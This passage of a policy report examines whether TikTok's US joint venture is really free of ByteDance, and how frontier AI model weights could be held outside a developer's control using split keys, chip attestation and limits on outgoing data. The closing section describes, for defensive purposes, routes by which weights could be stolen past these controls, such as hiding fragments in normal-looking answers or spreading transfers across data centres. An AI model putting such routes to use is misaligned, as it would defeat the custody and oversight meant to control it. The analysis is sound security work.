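- The two companies share machine-learning and AI models.
- ByteDance's staff use the results of searches on US data to test and debug features.

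These are allegations, but if true, they would be hard to reconcile with the Act on any reading. Ballou did not mark which of them come from the former employee, and he cites the accompanying affidavit to support the request for anonymity. The petitioners also claim more in places than their evidence shows. They write that ByteDance continues to "own and operate" the algorithm, but the joint venture's announcement, which they cite as evidence of the licence, assigns retraining and updating to the joint venture.

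Their best evidence comes from TikTok. In May 2024, while trying to have the Act struck down, the company's lawyers told the D.C. Circuit that moving all code development to a new owner quickly would be "impossible as a technological matter". They said new engineers would need years to learn the code well enough to maintain it. The engineers would also need ByteDance's software tools, which the lawyers said the Act prohibits.

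The deal closed 20 months later. Either TikTok's lawyers exaggerated the difficulty, or the joint venture found a way around it, or it still relies on ByteDance's engineers. Exaggeration is quite possible, because the lawyers wanted the court to see a sale as effectively a ban. The joint venture also inherited people from TikTok's US data security unit, who already had some relevant knowledge. But thousands of engineers wrote this code, and the joint venture has not shown publicly that it has enough engineers of its own to replace them.

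Anyone who takes custody of a system still under development faces the same problem, because they need people who can improve it and at first most of those people work for the former owner.

The petitioners also cite problems with the app in the days after the deal closed, when some users complained that their feeds were full of videos in Russian. The joint venture blamed an outage at an Oracle data centre. Ballou uses the episode to argue that the new owners are incompetent. It is poor evidence of Chinese control. If the joint venture's explanation is correct, the episode suggests that the US feed does depend on Oracle's machines.

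### What the court has and has not decided

The D.C. Circuit has so far dealt only with procedure in *Tan v. Trump*, No. 26-1047. In the *Tan v. Trump April 29 Per Curiam Order* (2026), three judges let the petitioners add the new allegations and let the former employee stay anonymous. They declined for now to speed up the case and put off deciding whether the petitioners could submit evidence. The decision to let the petitioners add the allegations does not indicate whether they are true.

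The government moved to dismiss the case on 21 May. The government's two main arguments, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Zhaocheng Tan v. Donald Trump*, concern timing and standing, and neither requires it to defend the licence.

The government argued that the petitioners sued too late, because the 90 days for a challenge began with the President's order of 25 September 2025 and they filed 161 days after it. The petitioners replied that the 90 days began on 22 January 2026, when the President announced his approval of the finished deal. They filed 42 days after that announcement.

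In September, the President determined that the deal would be a qualified divestiture "once its implementation agreements are executed", a condition that had not yet been met. The government can argue that the September order contains the only formal determination, and that a social media post in January was not another one. On that reading, the time to sue ran out on 24 December, four weeks before the deal closed and the joint venture published its account of who would do what. That would make the deal's final terms almost impossible to challenge, which seems an odd result for a law that provides for judicial review.

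Standing is a more serious obstacle for the petitioners. To sue in a federal court, a person must show a real injury that the defendant caused and the court can remedy. The two shareholders, Zhaocheng Anthony Tan (Alphabet, Google's parent) and Garrett Reid (Meta), say the deal hurt both companies by keeping a competitor in business. The government replied that such an injury is speculative and belongs to the company, not its shareholders. By the petitioners' own figures, Alphabet's shares fell about 0.5 percent and Meta's about 1.5 percent on the day of the September order, but shares often move that much for no clear reason.

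The former employee, who appears as John Doe, lost a job, which is an injury, but the government attributed the loss to a third party's independent decision. Reid may have a better claim as a TikTok user who fears his data could reach ByteDance. But the specific allegation is that ByteDance receives aggregated data, and totals covering millions of people do not show that anyone there has seen Reid's own records.

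The petitioners answered on 1 June that ByteDance "continues to access Americans' sensitive user data" (MLex, *Investors defend US case over TikTok divestiture deal*, 2026). The Justice Department repeated its two objections a week later (Foretek, *DOJ Says Timing, Lack Of Injury Doom TikTok Deal Challenge*, 2026).

On 20 July, two judges referred the motion to the panel that will hear the case. The government therefore failed to end the case early, but it can still win on timing or standing without the panel considering the algorithm. As of 16 November 2026, the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's copy of the docket showed no ruling.

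### The evidence that would settle it

On the public record, the joint venture probably runs the US recommender. Both the President's order and the joint venture's own account assign it that job, and the petitioners have offered no proof to the contrary. It is much less clear whether the joint venture could keep developing the recommender without ByteDance, partly because nobody outside the deal knows whether ByteDance can withdraw the licence.

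Four kinds of evidence would help:

| Evidence | Control has probably passed if ... | ByteDance probably keeps some control if ... |
|---|---|---|
| The licence agreement | ByteDance delivered a full copy that the joint venture may keep and change as it likes | The joint venture needs consent for changes, must accept updates, or could lose the licence at short notice |
| The history of code changes since January 2026 | The joint venture's engineers wrote the changes, and the US version has moved away from the global one | ByteDance's engineers wrote them, or the joint venture keeps copying in the global version |
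| Training records | The joint venture chose the data, the objective and the starting weights | Each round starts from a new ByteDance model with ByteDance's settings |
| A trial separation of several months | The joint venture maintains and improves the recommender without ByteDance's staff or tools | The service deteriorates or stops |

The code history would be the most useful of these for testing the former employee's account. It normally records who made each change and when, so an inspector could count how many changes to the recommender came from ByteDance. An employee of the joint venture could paste in ByteDance's work under their own name, but comparing the US code with the global code would expose most of this copying.

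Researchers would learn less from outside experiments. They can open test accounts and measure whether the feed favours some subjects over others, but ByteDance, the joint venture or the viewers themselves could have caused any slant they find.

The lawsuit could reveal some of the better evidence. A clerk's order of 21 August gave the government until 20 October to file a certified index of the documents behind the challenged decision. If the licence agreement is among them, the judges could compare its terms with the Act. Ballou has also told the court that the former employee can testify and face cross-examination, which would let the government test the claims about ByteDance's engineers.

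## Who checks that the joint venture keeps its promises?

The joint venture mostly checks itself, with help from Oracle. Outside auditors are supposed to certify its security program, and the Attorney General receives whatever the companies report to the government. TikTok offered similar checks in 2022, when ByteDance still owned all of TikTok. US officials rejected the offer because they did not think anyone could verify compliance. The 2026 deal brought in new owners but kept much of the old plan, so some of the officials' objections still apply.

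### The offer the government turned down

Project Texas, TikTok's plan to avoid a sale, cost $1.5 billion, according to Roll Call's *Obernolte, Johnson use tech backgrounds to question TikTok CEO* (2023). Under TikTok's outline of the plan, on file with the Maryland General Assembly, the security unit's board would answer to CFIUS and not to anyone at TikTok or ByteDance. Oracle and a second firm, the source-code inspector, would examine all software before it entered the secure part of Oracle's cloud, where only software they had approved could run.

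According to TikTok, Oracle would then compile the app, turning engineers' code into the program a phone runs, and deliver it to the app stores. Without that step, a company could show inspectors one version and ship another.

The government told ByteDance in March 2023 that the plan was not enough. David Newman, a senior national security official, explained why in a sworn declaration that the U.S. Department of Justice (2024) filed in the case over the Act.

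Newman's best-known objection was the volume of code. ByteDance had told officials in 2022 that the platform's source code had 2 billion lines, compared with about 50 million for Windows and 10 million for Zoom. Oracle estimated that a review would take three years even if the code never changed, and ByteDance updated it regularly.

Reviewing all of the roughly 2 billion lines of code in three years would mean reading about 1.8 million lines a day. TikTok's draft agreement allowed Oracle 180 days for the initial review, or about 11 million lines a day. If an engineer can carefully read 2,000 lines a day and works 250 days a year, reading all the code once in a year would take 4,000 engineers.

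TikTok's expert witness, Christopher Simkins, who had once represented the Justice Department on CFIUS, answered in the same case that nobody reviews code that way. He said that automated tools scan most of it, reviewers compare the open-source parts with the public originals, and people read only selected portions. After the initial review, they compare each update with the code they have already approved. Simkins also objected to the comparison with Windows and Zoom, because the 2 billion lines included everything on TikTok's servers, while the iPhone app had 18.6 million.

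At 2,000 lines a day each, 37 engineers could read the iPhone app's code in a year. But the app does not include the recommender, which runs on servers and decides what people see. Even reading the recommender's code would not fully explain its behaviour, since much of that depends on its weights. Simkins wrote that the review was meant to stop ByteDance or anyone else from secretly manipulating the algorithm, not necessarily to show how it makes decisions.

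Newman also objected that TikTok's staff could "heat" a video, meaning push it into more people's feeds by hand, without viewers knowing. The company used this tool to promote popular videos, but someone could use it to promote propaganda, and Oracle could not tell the difference from the code even if it read every line. Similarly, Newman argued, inspectors could see records leaving for ByteDance but could not tell whether an engineer needed them to fix a fault or a government wanted them for spying. Simkins replied that the US unit would control heating and keep records of it, and that the plan allowed only narrow transfers of data, on terms the government had to approve.

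Newman contrasted TikTok with a more ordinary CFIUS case. If a Chinese company invests in a business near a military base, the government can require a fence, a guard and a rule that no Chinese citizen may enter. It can then check for violations by comparing the logbook with the camera footage. TikTok's plan allowed so much legitimate contact with ByteDance that a violation might look the same as permitted work.

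Newman also thought the penalties were too weak. The draft let the government temporarily suspend the platform for certain violations, such as running unreviewed code. It could not do so just because it distrusted the algorithm or thought China could reach the data, and ByteDance could contest each step. Newman doubted that fines or prosecutions would deter Chinese agents. He also cited ByteDance's record, including a Forbes report that the company fired four internal auditors in 2022 for tracking journalists through their IP addresses.

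Will Farrell, then the US unit's security officer and now the joint venture's, testified that officials had not raised several of these points during the negotiations. He added that Oracle could begin with the riskiest code. In *TikTok Inc. v. Garland* (2024), the D.C. Circuit deferred to the government without deciding who was right. It treated the adequacy of Oracle's review as a question of judgment, but accepted that the plan would have reduced the risk somewhat.

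The sale addresses part of Newman's argument. He explained that security agreements work with companies that fear losing money but can fail with companies a hostile state controls. Most of the new owners are profit-seeking investors outside Beijing's control. But the sale did not shorten the code, and ByteDance still has commercial reasons to want American data. The White House adviser Peter Navarro called Oracle "the great firewall of America." When the deal took shape, critics called Oracle's role a repeat of the earlier plan, according to Bloomberg Law's *Oracle's Role in TikTok Security Panned as Rerun of Flawed Plan* (2025).

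### The checks in place now

The table lists the six main checks. Some entries are inferences from normal practice, because the contracts are not public.

| Check | Who does it | Who pays | Who sees the result | What follows a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source-code review | Joint venture, with Oracle's help | Probably the joint venture | Both companies; the Attorney General sees what they report | Not public |
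| Storage in Oracle's cloud | Oracle | Oracle's customers, the TikTok companies | Both companies; the Attorney General sees what they report | Not public |
| Bar on direct access by ByteDance staff | Joint venture; Oracle can log connections | Probably the joint venture | Both companies; the Attorney General sees what they report | Not public |
| Outside security audits | Cybersecurity firms, not named at the launch | Normally the audited company | The joint venture; the public may see certificates | Loss of a certificate |
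| Government oversight | Attorney General | Taxpayers | Attorney General and other officials | Further checks, or enforcement of the Act |
| CFIUS agreement with investors | CFIUS and the Attorney General | Taxpayers pay for monitoring; investors bear any penalty | CFIUS, under confidentiality rules | Presumably a financial loss; amount not public |

Project Texas had Oracle inspecting the code and a second firm inspecting Oracle's work. The joint venture now reviews the code, "assisted by" Oracle, according to Silver Lake's announcement, which mentions no second code inspector. It also doesn't mention HaystackID, OnDefend or Mandiant, the security companies TikTok's US unit hired as additional inspectors in 2024. In May 2026, Markey asked Oracle whether its employees would review any code at all, and whether anyone had finished reviewing what ByteDance originally delivered.

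More thorough inspection also slows updates, as Senator Markey's office (2026) pointed out. Suppose hackers are exploiting a flaw in the app and ByteDance supplies a repair. A two-week inspection would give the hackers two more weeks, but a one-hour inspection could miss something hidden in the repair. Inspectors can read a few hundred changed lines quickly, so short repairs are manageable. An urgent repair that arrives inside a large update is harder to handle.

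Storage and access are easier to check than code. Oracle runs the machines, so it can record connections and block those it does not recognize. Simkins argued that such controls protect data at least as well as code review does, which seems right, because a list of connections is much easier to examine than 2 billion lines of code. The ban on direct access by ByteDance staff also resembles Newman's fence, because any login would break it, whatever the purpose. However, the public's only evidence that the ban exists is the letter from the joint venture's own general counsel. The ban also would not stop the joint venture's staff from passing on search results, as the petitioners in *Tan v. Trump* allege they do.

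The outside audits use standards from three organizations:

- NIST, the US government's standards agency, publishes a general framework for managing cyber risk and a detailed catalogue of security controls, known as 800-53, that federal agencies use.
- ISO, an international standards body, publishes ISO 27001, which covers how an organization manages information security. Accredited firms certify companies against it.
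- CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, wrote its requirements for business dealings that could give China and certain other countries access to Americans' sensitive data.

Under these standards, an auditor can check whether the company cancels former employees' passwords, encrypts its data and reads its access logs. But the standards do not address whether a recommender favours one subject over another. The audited company also normally chooses the auditor, decides which systems the audit covers and keeps the detailed report confidential. The joint venture also promised "transparency reporting", which could provide some of the missing information if it describes violations and what the company did about them.

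The White House order of September 2025 made the Attorney General the government's representative under the framework agreement, which sets out the deal's main terms. Oracle and the joint venture send their information to that office, and Oracle may also share it with other officials. There are sound reasons for reporting to the Attorney General rather than the public. The Act already gives the Attorney General sole power to enforce it, and publishing every security weakness would help hackers.

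But the President also told the Attorney General to defend his finding that the deal satisfies the Act, and he described enforcement by states or private parties as an encroachment on his powers. If Oracle discovered that ByteDance's engineers were still running the feed, it would report this to the Attorney General, whose department is arguing in court to preserve the deal.

CFIUS, for its part, was to sign an agreement with some of the investors to make compliance in their financial interest. Its terms are not public, but the principle is simple. Suppose an investor could gain $50 million by overlooking a violation. If *p* is the chance that the government finds out and *F* is the penalty, then overlooking the violation pays unless

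*p* × *F* > $50 million

If the penalty were a fine of $100 million, the government would need more than a 50 percent chance of finding out. If the investor stood to lose a stake worth $2.1 billion, about the value of Oracle's, a 2.4 percent chance would be enough. A large penalty can therefore make up for patchy inspection, provided investors believe the government would impose it. This works best on investors who care mainly about money, and less well on one like MGX, which has a foreign government behind it.

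### Oracle as investor, host and inspector

Oracle owns shares in the joint venture, supplies it and inspects its code. If Oracle reported a serious violation, it could reduce the value of its stake and risk losing a large customer. US rules bar accounting firms from owning shares in the companies they audit because of this kind of conflict.

Oracle has another reason to stay silent. As the host, it could face the Act's penalties if officials decided that ByteDance was back in control.

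These interests also give Oracle strong reasons to keep ByteDance out. A scandal would hurt its investment and its reputation with the US government, a longstanding customer. Oracle has also worked with TikTok's code for years, and a newcomer would need a long time to catch up. These are good reasons to expect Oracle to prevent violations, but weaker reasons to expect it to report one that has already happened, especially if its own inspectors missed it. A second inspector with no shares in the joint venture would remove much of the problem, and Project Texas included one.

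### Contracts the public cannot read

President Trump approved the framework agreement without publishing it, and it still appears to be unpublished. Oracle's contract was also undisclosed on 29 May 2026, when Markey asked for a copy. Oracle had refused his staff's repeated requests for briefings.

The companies and the government have some reasons for secrecy. Businesses rarely publish their contracts, the law requires CFIUS to keep much of its work confidential, and a detailed description of the defences would help an attacker. But the parties could publish each company's duties and the penalties for breaking them without revealing how the network is built.

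TikTok's lawyers filed the 2022 draft agreement in court, which made its terms public, including the deadline for Oracle's first review. The public knows more about this security agreement, which the government rejected, than about the one it accepted. New America's *Trump's TikTok Deal Is Less About Security, and More About Consolidating Power* (2026) criticized weak, opaque oversight and the new owners' closeness to the administration, but could say only that Oracle and other experts would "likely" audit the code.

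### The government's $10 billion

The investors will reportedly pay the US government about $10 billion for brokering the deal. They paid the Treasury $2.5 billion after the deal closed and will make further payments, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed by TheWrap's *Trump Administration Poised to Pocket $10 Billion Fee for Brokering TikTok Deal*.

The fee is large compared with the joint venture's $14 billion valuation. At that valuation, the 80.1 percent that ByteDance does not own is worth about $11.2 billion. If the investors paid that price and the fee is extra, their total cost is about $21.2 billion, which implies a value of about $26 billion for the whole company. That is closer to analysts' estimates for TikTok's US business.

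The administration defends the fee as payment for the President's part in keeping TikTok in the country, including the negotiations with China. Taxpayers might also reasonably prefer that the Treasury, rather than the investors, benefit from a low purchase price.

The government is still due to receive about $7.5 billion. If those payments depend on the joint venture staying in business, the government would lose money by finding that the venture had broken its promises. The payment conditions are not public, so it is unclear how much of a conflict of interest they create. The sum is small next to federal revenue of roughly $5 trillion a year, and the administration's public credit for saving the app is probably a stronger reason not to look for problems.

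### The children's-privacy decree

The government's handling of an older promise gives some evidence of how firmly it will enforce the new ones. In February 2019 TikTok's predecessor, Musical.ly, settled federal charges that it had collected children's data illegally. It paid $5.7 million and accepted a consent decree, which a court can enforce. The decree required it to obey the children's privacy law, take down videos made by users under 13, and either destroy improperly collected data or get parents' consent, according to *A judge won't lift the order TikTok priced at $100m* (Constantin, 2026).

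In 2024 the Justice Department sued TikTok for breaking the same law. Newman cited ByteDance's failure to keep to the 2019 settlement as a reason to doubt that it would honour Project Texas.

By August 2026 the Justice Department had changed its position and agreed to settle its lawsuit against TikTok for $400 million. Law360's *TikTok Inks $400M Deal With DOJ To End Kids' Privacy Suit* describes this as one of the largest recoveries under the children's privacy law. TikTok would pay $300 million immediately and the other $100 million only if a court ended the 2019 decree. The department argued that TikTok had changed its owners, managers and privacy practices. It also said the app had made significant strides in protecting privacy, according to *TikTok will pay $400 million to settle Justice Department lawsuit* (Bell, 2026).

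In a tentative ruling, Judge George Wu wrote that neither side had shown that the decree's obligations were obsolete. According to Law360's *'So What?': Judge Pans DOJ Bid To End TikTok Consent Decree*, he said at a hearing on 21 September that he would not end the decree just because the department asked, and that the department had given him no information about why he should. MediaPost's *Judge Rejects FTC-TikTok Settlement Over Children's Privacy* (2026) described him as rejecting the $400 million settlement, but by Constantin's account of the terms, only the last $100 million depended on ending the decree.

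The department had a reasonable case, since TikTok's US app does have new owners and the children's privacy law would still apply without the decree. But a decree lets a judge act on a violation without waiting for the government to bring a new lawsuit, and the company and the government cannot cancel its obligations by themselves. No court is known to supervise the joint venture's security promises in this way, so the parties may be able to relax them privately.

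### A test of verifiable custody

Custody is verifiable if people who trust neither the former owner nor the custodian can still find out whether the custodian is keeping its promises. That requires four things:

1. An independent inspector, with no stake in the custodian and no other business to lose by reporting a violation.
2. Published terms, so that outsiders know what the custodian promised.
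3. Checkable evidence, meaning records in which a violation looks different from compliance and which someone outside the arrangement can examine.
4. A usable penalty, large enough to deter the custodian but not so drastic that no government would impose it.

The table gives the joint venture and the Project Texas draft up to two points for each. The scores are rough, and the joint venture's could change if it published more.

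| Requirement | Project Texas draft | Joint venture | Reason for the joint venture's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent inspector | 2 | 1 | Outside firms audit security, but the code inspector is a shareholder and supplier |
| Published terms | 1 | 0 | The main contracts appear to be unpublished |
| Checkable evidence | 1 | 1 | Access logs and code records should exist, but outsiders cannot examine them |
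| Usable penalty | 1 | 1 | The investors' agreement may contain one, but its terms are secret |
| Total out of 8 | 5 | 3 | |

The penalty deserves only one point despite the Act's enormous fines, because enforcing the Act would mean shutting down the app, which President Trump repeatedly put off. A smaller power to interrupt the service would be easier to use, but the D.C. Circuit warned that involving officials in the daily running of a communications platform would raise its own free-speech questions. Financial penalties for the investors would avoid both problems, so the unpublished CFIUS agreement may be the most useful part of the system.

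Project Texas was stronger on verification than the joint venture, but not necessarily safer. It left ByteDance as the owner of the company being inspected, so inspectors would have had more violations to catch. The joint venture's owners have less reason to help ByteDance, but the public has fewer ways to find out if they do.

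## How could model weights and training data be held outside a developer's control?

Oracle can guard TikTok's US data because the data is stored on Oracle's machines and people need permission to access it. A custodian for a frontier model would have a harder job, because the developer's engineers work with the weights every day and every server that handles customer requests needs a readable copy of them.

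Engineers have four main tools: encryption with a key that several parties share, chips that produce proof of which software they started, limits on how much data can leave a building, and fingerprints and logs that expose changes to training data. Most work on these tools aims to stop outside thieves. Keeping out the developer is harder, and no single tool is enough to do it.

### What a custodian would have to hold

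The finished model is only one of six assets that matter. The sizes below are rough figures for a model with one trillion parameters (individual weights).

| Asset | What it is | Rough size | What the developer could do with a hidden copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final weights | The finished model | 2 terabytes, at two bytes per weight | Run the model immediately |
| Training checkpoints | Snapshots saved during training | 12 terabytes or more each | Run an earlier version, or resume training |
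| Training data | Mostly text and code, plus images, audio and video | Tens of terabytes or more | Train a similar model, at great expense |
| Fine-tuning data | Examples and ratings that shape a trained model's behaviour | Gigabytes | Give another model similar skills and manners |
| Training code | The programs that run the training | Small enough to email | Train again, with enough chips and data |
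| Usage logs | Customers' questions and the model's answers | Grows every day | Improve the next model |

Checkpoints are larger than the finished model because they also store the running averages that the training program needs to resume. A checkpoint from the last week of training is nearly as good as the final weights, so a custodian that took only the final weights could leave the developer with a nearly equivalent model.

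The research organization RAND (2024) gave priority to protecting weights in *Securing AI Model Weights* because they combine the results of all the computing, data and research that went into a model. Training reportedly cost $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, while running a model of that period cost a fraction of a cent per thousand words or so. Anyone who takes the weights can run the model without paying to train it.

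RAND also thought weights were easier to secure than a model's architecture or training data. The architecture is compact enough for an engineer to memorize, and many employees need to know it. Developers often don't have exclusive control of their training data because they scrape it from public websites or buy it from commercial suppliers.

Holding a collection of public web pages outside a developer's control does little if the developer can collect them again. Some data is harder to replace: the cleaned and filtered selection of training data, the fine-tuning examples that paid experts wrote, and the usage logs, which nobody else has. The usage logs are the closest equivalent to TikTok's viewing records.

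No custodian can hold the staff's know-how, some of which can be passed on in a short conversation. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) found that code, documents, experiments and people's memories all contain parts of this know-how, and identified 44 ways it could leak.

### Where the copies normally sit

During training, the current weights are held in the memory of thousands of chips. The system regularly saves a copy of them, called a checkpoint, to storage, so that if a machine fails, the developer loses hours of work rather than weeks. A long run can leave hundreds of checkpoints in storage.

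Testing creates more copies, because teams load the model onto other machines to measure its abilities, look for dangerous behaviour and study its internal workings. In *Security*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, the speaker said that researchers' own hardware and laptops sometimes still hold weights, but expected developers to increasingly restrict weights to data centres.

Public release further increases the number of copies. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, listed its own service and the clouds of Amazon, Google and Microsoft among the places where customers could use Claude Opus 4.6. Versions of Claude for national security work run in Amazon's separate Secret and Top Secret clouds.

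It is easy to underestimate how many copies of a model a large service holds. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) reports that NVIDIA's B200, a chip for AI work, has about 183 gigabytes of usable memory. A server with eight of them has about 1.46 terabytes, too little for the 2-terabyte model in the table. But companies often compress the models they serve, sometimes to as few as 4 bits per weight. At that size, the same model takes up half a terabyte and fits comfortably in one server, so a service with 2,000 such servers could hold 2,000 complete copies.

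### Splitting the key

The simplest way to lock a stored model is to encrypt the file, which makes it unreadable without a secret number called the key. A 32-byte key is enough for a 2-terabyte file. Whoever has the key decides who can use the file, even if the file stays on the developer's disks.

If one custodian has the whole key, an attacker needs to bribe, threaten or hack only that custodian. Secret sharing, which the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979, avoids this by dividing the key among several parties, such as the developer, a regulator and three independent custodians. In a three-of-five scheme, rebuilding the key takes any three of the five parties.

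The method relies on the fact that it takes three points to fix a parabola. Suppose the key is 42. The program that splits it picks two random numbers, say 3 and 2, and forms

*f*(*x*) = 42 + 3*x* + 2*x*²

It gives the first holder *f*(1) = 47, and the others *f*(2) = 56, *f*(3) = 69, *f*(4) = 86 and *f*(5) = 107. It then erases the key and the formula. Any three holders can work out the parabola and read off its value at *x* = 0, which is the key. For the first three holders, the calculation comes to

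key = 3 × 47 − 3 × 56 + 69 = 42

The first two holders cannot do this alone, because for any key they might guess, some parabola passes through it and both of their points. Real systems use much larger numbers and arithmetic that wraps around like the hours on a clock. Two shares then reveal nothing about the key, however much computing power the holders have.

Any three of the five holders can open the file. Two can lose their shares without locking the others out, but any three can block access by refusing. Suppose each holder has a 10 percent chance of becoming corrupt in a given year, independently of the others. The chance that three or more do so is about 0.9 percent, compared with 10 percent for a single custodian. This calculation fails if the holders are not independent, for example because one government can compel all five or because they all store their shares with the same cloud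 company.

The scheme prevents fewer than three holders from opening the locked file, provided that the encryption is sound and nobody kept the key or an unlocked copy. If the developer's own computer generated the key, the holders would have to trust that the developer had erased it. It would be better for the holders to generate the key together, or to use a sealed device that never reveals it.

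Splitting the key protects weights only while they are encrypted. A chip needs the decrypted weights to run the model, so three holders must first unlock them. After that, anyone who controls the machine can copy the weights, and the holders cannot undo this by withdrawing their shares. Key splitting therefore works best for models that nobody is running, such as old checkpoints, backups, or a finished model awaiting permission for release.

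Anthropic already uses a weaker version of the same idea, in which a second employee must approve any request for access to its weights. It is weaker because Anthropic employs both the requester and the approver, and its own systems enforce the rule. A custodian could start by taking over the second approval.

### Secure hardware and attestation

Protecting weights in use requires hardware that keeps them hidden from the machine's operator. Intel and NVIDIA sell processors that can do this, using a feature called confidential computing. The processors create a protected area in memory, encrypt data that travels between chips, and detect tampering. They also provide attestation, a signed statement about what software they are running, which a remote party can check.

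A custodian could combine this with a split key as follows:

1. The manufacturer builds a secret identity key into each chip and publishes the information needed to check its signatures.
2. When a server starts, its hardware computes a fingerprint of the software it loads.
3. The chip signs the fingerprint with its identity key.
4. The key holders check the signature and compare the fingerprint with those of programs they have approved.
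5. If everything matches, three holders send their shares through an encrypted channel that ends inside the protected area.
6. The server rebuilds the key there, unlocks the weights and begins to answer questions.

The developer could then supply the program and pay for the servers without being able to read the weights. If the holders changed their minds, they could refuse to unlock the model the next time a server started. They could also require every server to restart once a week, so that a refusal would take effect on all of them within a week.

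Attestation lets outsiders check, without visiting the data centre, that each server runs the program inspectors approved. Under Project Texas, Oracle's compiling of the TikTok app was meant to ensure a similar match between the approved code and the code in use.

Attestation proves that a genuine chip started a particular program, but not that the program is safe. If an approved program contained a command for exporting the weights, the chip would still attest to it, so someone has to read the code. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for defending AI systems against the most capable states, would reduce that work by allowing only the minimum necessary software near the weights. All of that software would have to pass testing and be signed before it could run.

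Such a rule is tolerable for a finished model, whose serving program changes fairly slowly. It is much harder on researchers, who may write several new experiments a day and want to run them immediately. The draft standard would therefore reserve a "weight enclave", an isolated part of the network, for work that needs direct access to the weights, including training, fine-tuning and studying a model's internal workings. Other experiments would move outside it.

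Attestation also requires trusting the chip's maker and the chip's physical surroundings. Researchers have broken several generations of secure hardware, and chipmakers do not claim that their commercial designs can withstand attackers with physical access to the machine. A custodian would therefore also have to control the building to keep the developer out.

The underlying cryptography may also be vulnerable. The US National Security Agency warned on 2 December 2026 that recent discoveries by AI companies pose a "significant threat" to cryptographic systems (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*). The details are secret, but eight technology companies, including Oracle, urged organizations to move to newer methods designed to withstand quantum computers. A company can replace the encryption on a stored file in a day, but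 replacing the identity keys that manufacturers built into chips could mean replacing the chips.

The speed penalty is fairly small. Asad and Grunseid, of the company Confidential.ai, ran the same models on the same eight-chip server with and without protection. With a good configuration, protection made answering questions about 1 to 3 percent slower. A poor configuration made it 30 to 40 percent slower, mainly because each instruction sent to a protected chip takes longer and some software sends far more instructions than it needs to. On NVIDIA's older H100 chips, *Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek and Copik, 2025) measured a loss of 4 to 8 percent, which shrank as the chips handled more text at once. Checking the software adds little to the penalty. *EnclaveX* (2026), which describes a system that adds its own attestation, found no further slowdown in answering questions.

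Training lost more speed, 10 to 13 percent, because the chips constantly exchange results and have to encrypt all of that traffic. At a 12 percent loss, a 90-day training run would take about 102 days. The 10 to 13 percent range comes from a single server, while frontier training uses thousands. Asad and Grunseid did not measure the traffic between servers, so the slowdown for a full training run is unknown.

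In February 2026, Anthropic's candidate projects included a study of whether it could use confidential computing throughout its research and development, according to its *Previous goals*. By April it had chosen two other projects, one of which was a way to check that the model's answers come from a specific set of weights. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, the company had a prototype running on its live service by October and now signs all internal traffic of tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. This has already caught one rare, harmless fault.

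A custodian could use the same technique to confirm that customers were getting the model it had approved and not a secretly altered one. Someone other than the developer would have to run this check.

### Limits on outgoing data

Model weights are much larger than the text a model produces, so a custodian can also slow theft by limiting how fast data leaves the data centre. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026), a paper on compressing text with language models, explains that if only 10 gigabytes leave a data centre, nobody can have stolen more than 10 gigabytes, so the defender does not need to predict the method of attack.

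The weights of a model with one trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, take up 2 terabytes. Copying them out would take about 27 minutes at 10 gigabits a second, a fast but ordinary connection for a data centre, and about 23 days at 1 megabyte a second.

The difficulty is that the same connection has to carry the model's answers. Suppose an answer streams at 50 tokens a second and each token takes about 4 bytes. Each answer then needs 200 bytes a second, which gives the following comparison:

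| Limit on outgoing data | Time to copy 2 terabytes | Time to copy the 4-bit version (0.5 terabytes) | Answers the connection can carry at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 gigabits a second | 27 minutes | 7 minutes | About 6 million |
| 100 megabytes a second | 5.6 hours | 1.4 hours | 500,000 |
| 1 megabyte a second | 23 days | 6 days | 5,000 |
| 100 kilobytes a second | 231 days | 58 days | 500 |

A limit of 1 megabyte a second on outgoing data would suit a model that only a developer's own staff use. A popular chatbot might need a hundred times as much, and someone could then copy out its weights in an afternoon. Compression helps somewhat, because text shrinks much more than weights do. If compression reduced the answers to a tenth of their size, 10 megabytes a second would be enough for a service with 500,000 simultaneous answers, and copying the full weights at that rate would take 2.3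 days.

*Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* also suggests a more radical arrangement. The most capable model would send only very short replies to a weaker model outside the barrier, and the weaker model would write the full answer. The most capable model could then work under a much tighter limit.

The times in the table assume that the thief can use the whole connection. If genuine answers fill 90 percent of a 1-megabyte-per-second limit, only a tenth is left for the thief, and copying 2 terabytes takes 231 days. A thief who controls the server could go faster by sending pieces of the weights in place of real answers, but customers would complain about the gibberish. Pieces hidden inside normal-looking answers would be harder to spot.

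*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) proposes to detect pieces of model weights hidden in outgoing text by checking whether the model would have produced that text. It also recommends a "one-in-one-out" rule, under which a server may send a message only in reply to a request. An intruder's program could not then start a transfer on its own, and each reply would be traceable to a customer whose identity the company had checked.

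Limiting how fast data can leave does not by itself limit the total. At 1 megabyte a second, a thief could take a whole 2-terabyte model in 23 days, so someone has to notice the theft before then. Keeping the whole model from leaving within a year, even if nobody noticed, would require a limit of about 63 kilobytes a second, which is enough for around 300 answers at once. Thiergart and colleagues want a limit that works even when theft goes undetected, but they leave the figure open. They also warn that the method works only if the model is much larger than the output people need from it.

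The limit also has to cover every route by which the model could leave. If ten data centres hold the model and each allows 1 megabyte a second, thieves could take a different tenth from each and have the whole model in 2.3 days. A 2-terabyte drive that can hold the model fits in a pocket, so a network limit is of little use without guards and searches at the door.

Who enforces the limit matters too. Anthropic has network controls that make the transfer of terabytes slower and easier to detect. *SNAS* (2026) describes how such controls can run in software, using a system that the cloud data company Snowflake applies to customers' programs. A small program looks up the permitted rate and stamps each packet of data with the earliest time it may leave. An administrator can change the rate by editing a setting, so the system would be a poor barrier against the company itself. Thiergart and colleagues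 call for hardware that enforces a fixed maximum. If the custodian owned that hardware, the developer's administrators could not raise the limit.

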